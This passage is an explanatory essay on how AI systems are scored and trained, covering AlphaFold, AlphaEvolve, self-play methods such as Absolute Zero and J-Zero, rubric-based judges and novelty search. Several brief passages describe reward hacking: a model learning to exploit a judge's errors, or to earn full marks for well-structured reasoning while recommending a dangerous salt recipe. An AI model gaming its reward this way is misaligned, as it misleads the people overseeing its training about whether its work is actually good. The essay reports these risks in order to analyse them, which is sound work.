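A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does in the body. Hassabis gives an estimate of 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes for a typical protein, so trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Finding a single protein's shape by experiment can take years.

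Since 1994, John Moult has run a contest called CASP every two years. Teams predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, and the organisers compare the predictions with structures found in the laboratory. To be useful to experimenters, a prediction needed an average error of less than one ångström, about the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy in the 2020 contest, and the organisers declared the problem solved. DeepMind then predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over two million researchers have used the results.

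The fixed score let outsiders confirm the success without taking DeepMind's word for it. But a score alone had not been enough to solve the problem. CASP had been running for 24 years when the first AlphaFold entered in 2018, and Hassabis notes that there had not been much progress for a decade before that.

AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that thousands of experimenters had determined and pooled in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Its designers built evolutionary and physical constraints into the network. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold had no rules for checking whether a guess was right, so it depended on the laboratories' answers. Its success is excellent evidence that a clear score is valuable, but it doesn't provide any evidence that a system can do this kind of science without human data.

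### AlphaEvolve: scoring programs instead of answers

A problem doesn't need an answer key if a computer can score any answer that turns up. Nobody knows the best way to pack 11 hexagons, but a short program can check that none of them overlap and measure the hexagon around them. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on problems of this kind by evolving computer programs:

1. A person describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program, along with an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
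2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and includes them in a prompt to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code, which produces new programs.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
5. The best of the working programs join the collection, and the next round starts from there.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, where the language model supplies the mutations and the evaluator determines which programs survive. If only the top scorer survived, every later program would descend from one early success. AlphaEvolve therefore preserves variety, for instance by keeping separate populations or saving the best programs of different lengths, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

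AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and in 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving compounds for larger grids, because each can be treated as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones. For grids with 1,024 rows, repeating this split five times takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer. Anyone can check the method by working through the algebra.

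AlphaEvolve builds on human examples, since its language model was trained on a great deal of human code. The loop improves the programs but doesn't change the model. As Wei observes, AlphaEvolve also specialises completely in the problem it is given. This would usually be a fault, because most machine learning aims to do well on unseen cases, but a single good answer to an important unsolved problem is valuable on its own.

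Most of AlphaEvolve's practical uses so far are in computing. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code. One of the newest uses, from May 2026, is on Google's TPU chips, for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Other groups have built similar systems, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on Google's models.

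This approach depends on a good evaluator, which can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts worked for many months to uncover the hidden constraints and scoring that would guide the system to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only when they saw early results. A health ministry is unlikely to need less time to define its goals this precisely.

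### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own tasks

People still choose AlphaEvolve's problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses its own. One language model acts as both a proposer, which invents small programming tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. A program executor provides the correct answers by running code.

Each task has a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. For example, a program might sort a list and return the second number. Given that program and the list 4, 1, 3, the solver has to work out that the output is 3. In the reverse task, it is given the program and the output 3 and has to find a list that produces it. In the third kind of task, it is given example inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

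The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the task several times and calculates its success rate, s:

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. It receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never completes, because there is little to learn from such a task. Like an opponent of equal strength in Go, this scheme keeps the tasks within reach as the system improves.

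Zhao and colleagues report that their best model averaged 1.8 points higher on coding and mathematics tests than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Two versions with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. Larger models gained more across both subjects, with an improvement of 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

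However, the "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to this extra training. Zhao and colleagues started with models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen series, that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and moves, but a language model with random weights would produce gibberish, leaving the executor almost nothing to grade.

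Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied how much self-play training adds to the original model. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts succeeds. The trained models solved more problems than the originals when given few attempts but fewer when given many, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

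An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. With one attempt at each, the trained model averages 30% and the original 5.5%. With 500 attempts at each, both almost certainly solve A, but the original has a 99% chance of solving B, compared with 39% for the trained model. Training has made the model much more reliable on A without letting it solve anything new.

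Chae and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-play is "bounded by the base model". They argue formally that training can't lead to solutions to which the original model assigns no probability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is on solutions too rare to turn up during training. In their experiments, the proposer set harder tasks over time while the model's outputs became less varied, which makes rare solutions even less likely to appear. Rewarding the proposer most for tasks with a 50% success rate reduced accuracy by 2%. The experiments covered only one system and two fairly small models, and larger models may behave differently.

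The executor also checks only the answer, so the reasoning behind it can go wrong unnoticed. A version built on Meta's Llama model occasionally produced a worrying train of thought, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment" and cite as a reason for work on safer training.

### Mathematics in 2026

Checkable scores are most developed in mathematics. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a language called Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Not every proof comes in this form. When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* offered a machine-checked proof for each of its results.

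On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

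About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and some did. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covered the first withdrawals. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without Lean checks. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, since outsiders can't otherwise tell how often it succeeds.

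A Lean proof shows only that a formal statement follows from the axioms, so somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the published paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

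Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or credits earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean doesn't test whether people can follow the argument, either. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the October manuscripts "AI slop", while Michael Douglas of Harvard says their release began a new era for mathematics. Both can be right, because a proof can be correct and important but almost unreadable.

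These results strongly support Wei's prediction that AI will solve what it can easily check. But programmers and mathematicians had spent more than a decade building Lean and its library of formal definitions, and medicine and agriculture have nothing like it. Even with Lean, more than half of the main results in the October release still had no machine check.

### What is lost in the conversion

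If a task has no checkable answer, researchers can try to rewrite it so that it has one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, did this for creative writing and questions of opinion. They took about 20,000 requests from existing collections, each with two responses, one already marked as better. The model had to read both and pick the better one instead of writing its own. A simple program could then check whether it had picked the marked response.

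Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared this with the usual method, in which a separate model trained on preferences scores each response. Across seven tests of writing, conversation and following instructions, a 14-billion-weight model trained mainly on multiple choice averaged 40.76 points, against 37.47 for the usual method. When both methods used the same requests, the gap narrowed to 1.75 points. For a model that had not been trained to reason before answering, the gain was only half a point.

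So practice in choosing answers can improve a model's writing. But when the model trained on multiple choice alone, its responses became very short, presumably because it only had to give a letter. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added back a little of the usual training, scored by the kind of learned judge they were trying to avoid.

The conversion also changes what counts as correct. The program can confirm that the model chose A, but A is right only because someone preferred it earlier. Suppose a ministry converted its food policy into questions of this kind, such as whether a region should subsidise grain or provide school meals, and took the answers from a panel of officials. A system could learn to agree with the panel every time without anyone finding out which policy feeds more children. It could never earn a reward for a third policy better than both. Silver and Sutton call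 this prejudgement, and a mechanical check of the answer doesn't remove it.

AlphaFold's contest avoided this problem because its answers came from measurements of real proteins. The way to judge a converted problem is therefore to check where its answers come from. A multiple-choice question would be much more informative if its two options were planting dates that farmers had already tried, and the correct answer was the date that gave the larger harvest.

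### How much of the problem the pieces cover

Even a faithful conversion usually covers only part of a larger problem. Suppose that a new treatment takes 12 years to reach patients, of which scientists spend three finding the right molecule. If AI could find it in a day, patients would still wait nine years. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

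Here f is the fraction of the total time that the step took before it was improved, and s is how many times faster the step has become. If f = 0.25, the whole process can become at most a third faster, however large s is. Much of the remaining time goes on trials in patients, which no simulator can yet replace.

This calculation can underestimate the value of solving one piece of a problem, because it assumes that the other steps stay the same. A better molecule may be less likely to fail in trials. A vaccine that keeps at room temperature spares a rural clinic the cost of a refrigerator. AlphaFold's predictions have also helped researchers with problems very different from the original contest, including antibiotic resistance and enzymes that digest plastic.

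A harder difficulty is that the pieces of a problem may not fit together, even if each has a good score. One program might choose crops for the most calories per hectare and favour cassava, which yields heavily but starts to spoil within days of harvest. Another might plan storage for the least waste and favour dry grain. A better score for both would be the number of calories that people actually eat. But no better score will settle the conflict between cheap grain and farmers' incomes. People still have to divide up the problem and decide how to balance the pieces against one another.

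Hassabis expects this approach to handle larger parts of real problems. In his lecture, he looks ahead to a "virtual cell" and conjectures that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, accurate simulators could eventually cover much of biology, and far more of medicine would meet his criteria. A better simulator would solve only part of the problem of hunger, though. It might predict exactly how a grain subsidy would affect farmers and townspeople, but there would still be no objective for scoring those effects.

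## The case for letting a trained judge give the score

People often weigh farmers' incomes against the price of bread without first writing down an objective. Someone who can't define good advice can often still tell which of two pieces of advice is better. Supporters of a learned judge want to use that ability by collecting people's judgements, training a model to predict them, and using that model's scores as the reward for a second model. Such a judge can score an answer to almost any question within seconds, so nobody has to wait for a harvest or look for a smaller question that a computer can check.

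Companies already train chatbots this way. The newer question is how far a judge can take a system when people stop supplying fresh judgements.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Raters who give marks out of ten use the scale differently, so developers usually ask them which of two answers is better. A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual training method relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

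P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.1 raises the leader's chance to 75%. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale. For each comparison, training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats the other)

Suppose a rater reads two answers to a question about high blood pressure. Answer A suggests less salt, a daily walk and a check-up, while answer B recommends a herbal tea. The rater prefers A, but the reward model scores A at only 0.2 and B at 1.0. The formula gives A a 31% chance of winning, so the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. When they reach 0.7 and 0.5, A's chance is 55% and the loss is 0.60. The push on the scores is proportional to 1 − P, so it has shrunk from 0.69 to 0.45. The network therefore learns most from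 the comparisons it gets most wrong. Because the same weights score every answer, training on this pair also changes the scores of answers that nobody has compared.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a high score shows that an answer beats others, not that it is good. Training a system to maximise the score also hides disagreement among raters. If 60% of them would rather subsidise grain than provide school meals, the best fit records the split accurately by giving the subsidy a lead of 0.41. But the trained system will act as if all the raters agreed and recommend the subsidy every time.

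### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric shows why one answer scored higher than another, which a single number doesn't. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rubric. Some ask for a graded mark on each aspect of an answer, such as accuracy or tone. Others reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question, as in HealthBench, a test of health advice.

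The judge, usually a language model, checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

Each g is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that criterion. Here is an invented rubric for a parent who asks what to do about a two-year-old with diarrhoea:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
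| Recommends a rehydration drink | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names signs of dehydration that need urgent care | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises the parent to keep feeding the child | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warns against medicines that stop diarrhoea | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Answer A is a plan for the night, with small sips from a spoon and the child's usual food. Answer B starts with the danger signs, so the parent can decide whether to leave for a clinic at once, and then recommends a packet of rehydration salts. Both are good answers, and the rubric gives them the same reward although they share little wording.

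Answer C gets full marks, but its recipe for the drink has six level teaspoons of salt and half a teaspoon of sugar in a litre of water. The usual home recipe has those amounts the other way round, and a drink that salty could poison a small child. The rubric doesn't cover the recipe, but a judge with medical knowledge might notice the error.

Adding a criterion for the recipe would help, but a weighted sum would still let good marks elsewhere make up for a dangerous error. A gate is stricter because failing it sets a low score regardless of the other marks. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts gates ahead of its rubric for web applications. An application with invalid code gets 0, and one that fails to run gets 0.1. One that runs gets more than 0.2, with the exact score depending on which requirements it misses. A health rubric could likewise give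 0 to any dangerous answer, but somebody would have to list the dangers first.

Experts can't write a rubric for each of many thousands of questions, so developers often have a language model do it. A judge can do worse with these rubrics than with none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge on 350 difficult pairs of answers. It picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, and 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone.

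Shen and colleagues used eight sample answers to improve the rubrics. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, their method splits it into finer ones. It drops criteria that repeat others or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and it reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree. In the diarrhoea rubric, for instance, "names danger signs" and "explains when to see a doctor" would count much the same advice twice. These changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 73.3%, a large improvement, but the judge is still wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs, and a system in training may learn to exploit its errors.

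### Changing the reward during training

A rubric that works well at the start of training can stop working as the system improves. Developers often sample several answers to the same question and reward each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Once every answer recommends a rehydration drink, a criterion that gives 3 points for doing so raises each score and the average by 3, so it no longer affects the rewards.

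*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write video scripts. During training, the model writes eight scripts for each request. When all eight get full marks on a criterion, a language model looks for differences that the rest of the rubric misses and replaces the criterion with a new one about them. The judge then rescores the same eight scripts. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story included every element the user had asked for. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues, and the scripts' marks on it ranged from zero to full.

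The method worked best when the new criteria targeted flaws instead of desirable qualities. That version averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for training with a fixed rubric for each request. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and gave these final scores, so the result could partly reflect what GPT-5.4 rates highly. But five doctoral students who compared 60 pairs of scripts also favored the new method. The majority preferred its script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

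For the diarrhoea question, this method might replace the criterion on rehydration drinks with one on the recipe, if the language model detected that the recipes differed. The system's answers could then stop meeting the old criterion. In the video experiments, however, later scripts still largely met the earlier criteria.

A new criterion doesn't always repair a faulty reward. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with unsupported statistics. If the judge marks everything on a sliding scale, adding a criterion about evidence may still leave the total high, whereas a penalty for unsupported claims would bring it down. The system can therefore change the criteria, how the judge marks them, and how the marks combine. Every five training steps, an AI designer examines recent answers and their rewards, proposes several changes, and tests them on the same answers.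 It adopts the best change, or keeps the current system if none helps.

Three AI judges then scored the trained models on writing and roleplay. EvoRS raised the starting model's writing score by 2.1 points, but the best of four rival methods came within half a point of that. EvoRS raised the roleplay score by 4.8 points, while all four rivals lowered it slightly.

Li and colleagues also used the final version of the reward system throughout a new run. This model scored 60.6 on roleplay, slightly below the untrained model's 60.9 and well below the 65.7 that EvoRS had reached by changing the rewards during training. An untrained model may learn little from a reward that suits a skilled one, much as a beginner at Go learns little from losing every game to a champion. If so, no single rubric would work throughout training, even one chosen with perfect hindsight.

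### Rewarding the structure of the reasoning

Another approach does without a judge during training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the structure of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Their program splits the reasoning into steps and groups similar steps together, so that planning might form one group and calculation another. It draws a link between two groups whenever the model moves directly from one to the other. The reward is

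reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C measures how often two groups that link to the same group also link to each other. L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups.

If a model plans, calculates and checks in a straight line, planning and checking have no direct link, so C = 0. The three distances are 1, 1 and 2, which makes L = 4/3 and the reward 0.43. If the model goes back from checking to planning, the three groups form a triangle, and C, L and the reward are all 1.

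Using a trained judge instead of the correct answers worked well in mathematics. A model with 4 billion weights averaged 72.2% on four tests, up from 64.5%. It reached 71.7% when its reward came from the correct answers, but a gap this small between single runs means little. On WildBench, a collection of open-ended requests from real users, the model's score rose from 29.9 to 40.3.

Wang and colleagues still needed judges to measure the improvement on open-ended requests, and the result depended on the judge. The gain was 10.4 points with GPT-4o, but only 4.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4 with Claude Sonnet 5.

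They also acknowledge that a model could exploit the reward. It could plan, calculate, check and plan again, then recommend the salty drink and still earn full marks. In mathematics, well-structured answers are more likely to be correct. When Wang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each competition problem and chose the one with the best structure, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice. Applying the method to food policy would require a similar link between well-organised reasoning and good policy, which these experiments don't test.

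### The ceiling set by a fixed judge

A judge that never changes will eventually hold a system back. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed judge can push a system only towards preferences the judge has already learned. Once the system's answers are so good that the judge can't tell which is better, its scores give the system nothing more to learn from. Two methods from 2026 are designed to overcome this limit without new human judgements. G-Zero removes the judge, and J-Zero trains it alongside the system.

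In G-Zero, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in May, a model called the Proposer writes a question and a hint. A second model, the Generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The Proposer's reward depends on how much less likely the hint makes the Generator's unaided answer:

δ = average of [log p(word without the hint) − log p(word with the hint)]

The average covers every word in the unaided answer. If each word had a probability of 0.5 before the hint and 0.25 after it, δ would be ln 2, or 0.69. An easy question gives a δ near zero, because the hint adds nothing. Separate penalties discourage the Proposer from writing long hints and repeating questions.

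The Generator then trains to favour the hinted answer over the unaided one, so that it learns to answer that way without the hint. This assumes the hinted answer is better, but a false hint, for example that a dehydrated child mainly needs salt, could change the answer just as much as a true one. Huang and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible policy in a simplified setting, but the guarantee weakens as more of the hinted answers are worse than the unaided ones.

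G-Zero reports gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, and 5.21 points on a mathematics competition. When Chu and colleagues ran G-Zero on models of two sizes to compare it with their own method, it gained an average of only 1.3 points with one and 2.1 with the other across three tests with no checkable answers.

### How J-Zero trains its own judge

J-Zero, which appeared in August 2026, has three roles. The Challenger writes tasks, the Solver answers them, and the Judge scores the answers between 0 and 1. Each round has three stages:

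1. The Challenger learns to write harder tasks. Its reward for a task is 1 minus the average score of the Solver's answers, less a penalty if the task resembles others in the batch.
2. The Solver practises on the tasks where its answers' scores vary most, and receives the Judge's score as its reward. Tasks where every answer gets a similar score would teach it little.
3. The Judge trains on new pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

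For example, if the Solver's answers to a task score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the Challenger earns 0.4 before any penalty.

The third stage requires knowing which answer in each pair is better. Using the Judge's own scores to decide this could reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues rank the answers by how the system produced them. They assume that the Solver's answer beats the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer. They also assume that an answer built from parts beats one that the Solver writes in a single attempt. For example, to plan a family's week in Paris, the Challenger might split the task into travel, hotels, activities, restaurants and layout. The Solver handles each part, and the Challenger combines the results. These combined answers are meant to show the Judge a standard that the Solver can't yet reach in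 one attempt.

The table gives average scores for a model with 4 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. R-Zero is an earlier method that rewards the answer that most of the model's attempts produce.

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Tasks without checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
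| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero beat R-Zero by 4.2 points on checkable tasks and 8.0 on uncheckable ones, averaged over this model and one with 8 billion weights. It improved through all ten rounds of training, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second. The advantage was much smaller on a model from Meta's Llama series, at 1.1 and 0.3 points.

The version with a fixed Judge supports the idea of a ceiling, since it kept pace with the trained-Judge version for about three rounds and then levelled off. But it still achieved most of the improvement over the original model, with 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 on uncheckable ones. It also beat both rival methods. Much of J-Zero's success therefore comes from starting with a good Judge, and training the Judge adds to it. A bigger Judge isn't always better. Using one with 3 billion weights led to a score of 22.3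 on uncheckable tasks, compared with 20.8 for the standard Judge of 8 billion.

Most of the gain on tasks whose answers can't be checked came from AlpacaEval, where the model's win rate against the older GPT-4 Turbo rose from 6% to 29%. On a set of harder requests, its win rate against OpenAI's o3-mini rose only from 2.5% to 4.8%.

### Whether the assumed orderings hold

Chu and colleagues tested their two assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model outside the loop, pick the better answer in each pair. It chose the Solver's answer over the Challenger's 87.9% of the time in the first round, but only about 66% later. They attribute the fall to harder tasks, on which the Solver and Challenger both do badly.

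The other assumption, that the answer built from parts is better, was usually wrong at first. Claude preferred that answer in only 21.1% of the first round's pairs, and in fewer than half until the fourth round. The figure later reached 70 to 80%, once the Solver could handle the parts reliably. The Judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so by this measure only about 55% of its labels were right in the first round.

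J-Zero improved anyway, and removing either kind of pair made the final results worse. A reward model can still learn the right order when some labels are wrong at random, as long as most are right, though the gaps between its scores will be smaller. Systematic errors are more worrying. An answer assembled from parts may be longer or have more headings, and the Judge could learn to reward those features instead of quality. There is some evidence against this. On an independent test of reward models, the Judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs in which the better answer had a plainer style.

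All of this evidence comes from tasks such as letters, explanations and travel plans, which usually divide neatly into parts. Food policy often doesn't. For example, a crop plan that favours cassava can conflict with a storage plan that favours dry grain. The Challenger is supposed to resolve such conflicts when it combines the parts, but it isn't trained to give good answers, which is why J-Zero ranks the Challenger's answers below the Solver's.

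### What "zero data" leaves in

J-Zero's full title describes its method as self-evolution "from Zero data". That description fits the ten-round loop, because nobody supplies tasks or labels during it. But the Challenger and Solver begin as a language model that has learned from a vast amount of human text, as do the models that Zhao and colleagues trained with Absolute Zero. The Judge begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preferences that people and AI curated together. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random weights.

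The final scores on uncheckable tasks also depend on judges. Chu and colleagues used two other language models to grade the answers, one from the same Qwen family as the Solver. The results show that J-Zero's answers get increasingly high scores from other models trained on human writing and preferences. Those scores are probably a reasonable guide to whether people would like a resignation letter, but weaker evidence about whether a medical plan would work.

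For many health questions, the human knowledge in a judge is an advantage. Doctors already know how to treat a dehydrated child, and a judge that has learned their standards could help a chatbot give sound advice to parents far from a clinic. But nobody can yet answer some questions, such as whether an untried planting date would raise the harvest. For those, the judge's score is still what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, and more rounds of training would not replace a field trial.

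Training can start with much less. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes models that begin with random weights and never see human text during training, which is much closer to how AlphaGo Zero began. A generator writes small computer programs, and a learner practises predicting their output. The generator gets a higher reward for programs at the edge of what the learner can handle. With more computing power, the learner became steadily better at predicting real-world data it had never seen. But the output of random programs contains no information about how people would weigh cheap bread against farmers' incomes, so a judge of food policy would still have to learn that from people.

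## The case for searching without a fixed goal

Measured results, checkable scores and trained judges all give a system a number to maximise. Some researchers think it is a mistake to fix the objective in advance, and they propose two very different alternatives. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who developed their ideas at the University of Central Florida, would have a system look for whatever is new, because they think rewarding progress towards an ambitious goal often misdirects the search. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, would keep the goal but have the machine treat it as unknown and learn it from people.

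### How a goal can mislead a search

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman argue that the intermediate discoveries they call stepping stones rarely resemble what they lead to, so selecting for closeness to the goal tends to eliminate them. They point out that nobody was trying to invent rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues. A judge in 1920 who rewarded bands for sounding like Elvis Presley would probably have passed over much of the music that led to him.

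In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give a smaller example, a woven finger trap that tightens when you pull. To escape, you first have to push your fingers further in. Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive when it leads a search in the wrong direction like this. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful its score is for choosing a direction.

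Historical examples can't settle whether it is better to search without a fixed goal, because anyone can pick them in hindsight, and AlphaFold is a good example in favor of having one. Lehman and Stanley therefore ran an experiment.

### Novelty search and the maze

They used simulated robots in a maze, each controlled by a small neural network. Their algorithm, novelty search, repeats four steps:

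1. Each robot moves through the maze for a fixed time, and the program records where it ends up.
2. The program scores each robot by how far its final position is from those of other robots.
3. Robots with a high enough score enter a permanent archive.
4. The networks with the highest scores produce slightly altered copies, which form the next generation.

The novelty score of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

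ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

The neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, come from the archive and the current population. The designer chooses the distance measure, which in the maze was the squared distance between final positions.

Suppose k is 3 and a robot stops in a dead end near the goal, where its nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 2 units away. Its score is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Another robot stops in an empty corridor far from the goal, where its nearest neighbours are 10, 10 and 20 units away, and scores (100 + 100 + 400)/3 = 200. Goal-directed search would favour the first robot, while novelty search favours the second. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

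Lehman and Stanley compared this with two other versions of the same evolutionary method, one that rewarded closeness to the goal and one that chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random choice of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
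| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting by distance to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot. Its robots walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. In a later test by another group, *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), goal-directed search never solved the hardest maze in 100 runs, while novelty search solved it 48 times.

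These results are striking, but the researchers designed the mazes to be deceptive, and Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. The result most relevant to hunger comes from the maze without outer walls. There, robots could earn high scores by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. Food policy also has few limits on what can be tried, so a search for novelty could reward policies that are new but useless, such as a grain subsidy paid only on Tuesdays.

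Novelty search depends on many quick trials as much as AlphaGo Zero did. Its successful runs in the hard maze averaged about 35,000 trials. A search over farming methods would need a simulator to run anywhere near that many.

A designer must also decide how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search worked well when it tracked a robot's position at 200 points along its route, and still worked, though about three times more slowly, when it recorded only which of 16 squares the robot ended in. But only 11 of 40 runs succeeded when the description was just the distance from the goal, because robots equally far from the goal on opposite sides were treated as identical. The description has to preserve the differences that matter. Position is an obvious choice for a maze, but for a health service a designer could choose deaths, costs, waiting times or patients' trust, and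 each choice would send the search in a different direction.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search doesn't try to improve a solution once it has found one. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) brings back a measure of quality but uses it only to compare solutions of the same kind. Its algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into cells according to features that the user chooses. It repeatedly picks a solution from a random cell, alters it, and finds the new version's cell. It keeps the new version if that cell is empty or if the new version performs better than the solution already there.

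One suggested use is drug design, with a molecule's effectiveness as the measure of quality and its size, cost and perishability as the features. A drug that keeps without refrigeration would stay in the collection as long as no drug with similar features worked better, even if a refrigerated drug were twice as effective. The search could then build on it to find a better drug, or a clinic with no refrigerator could use it.

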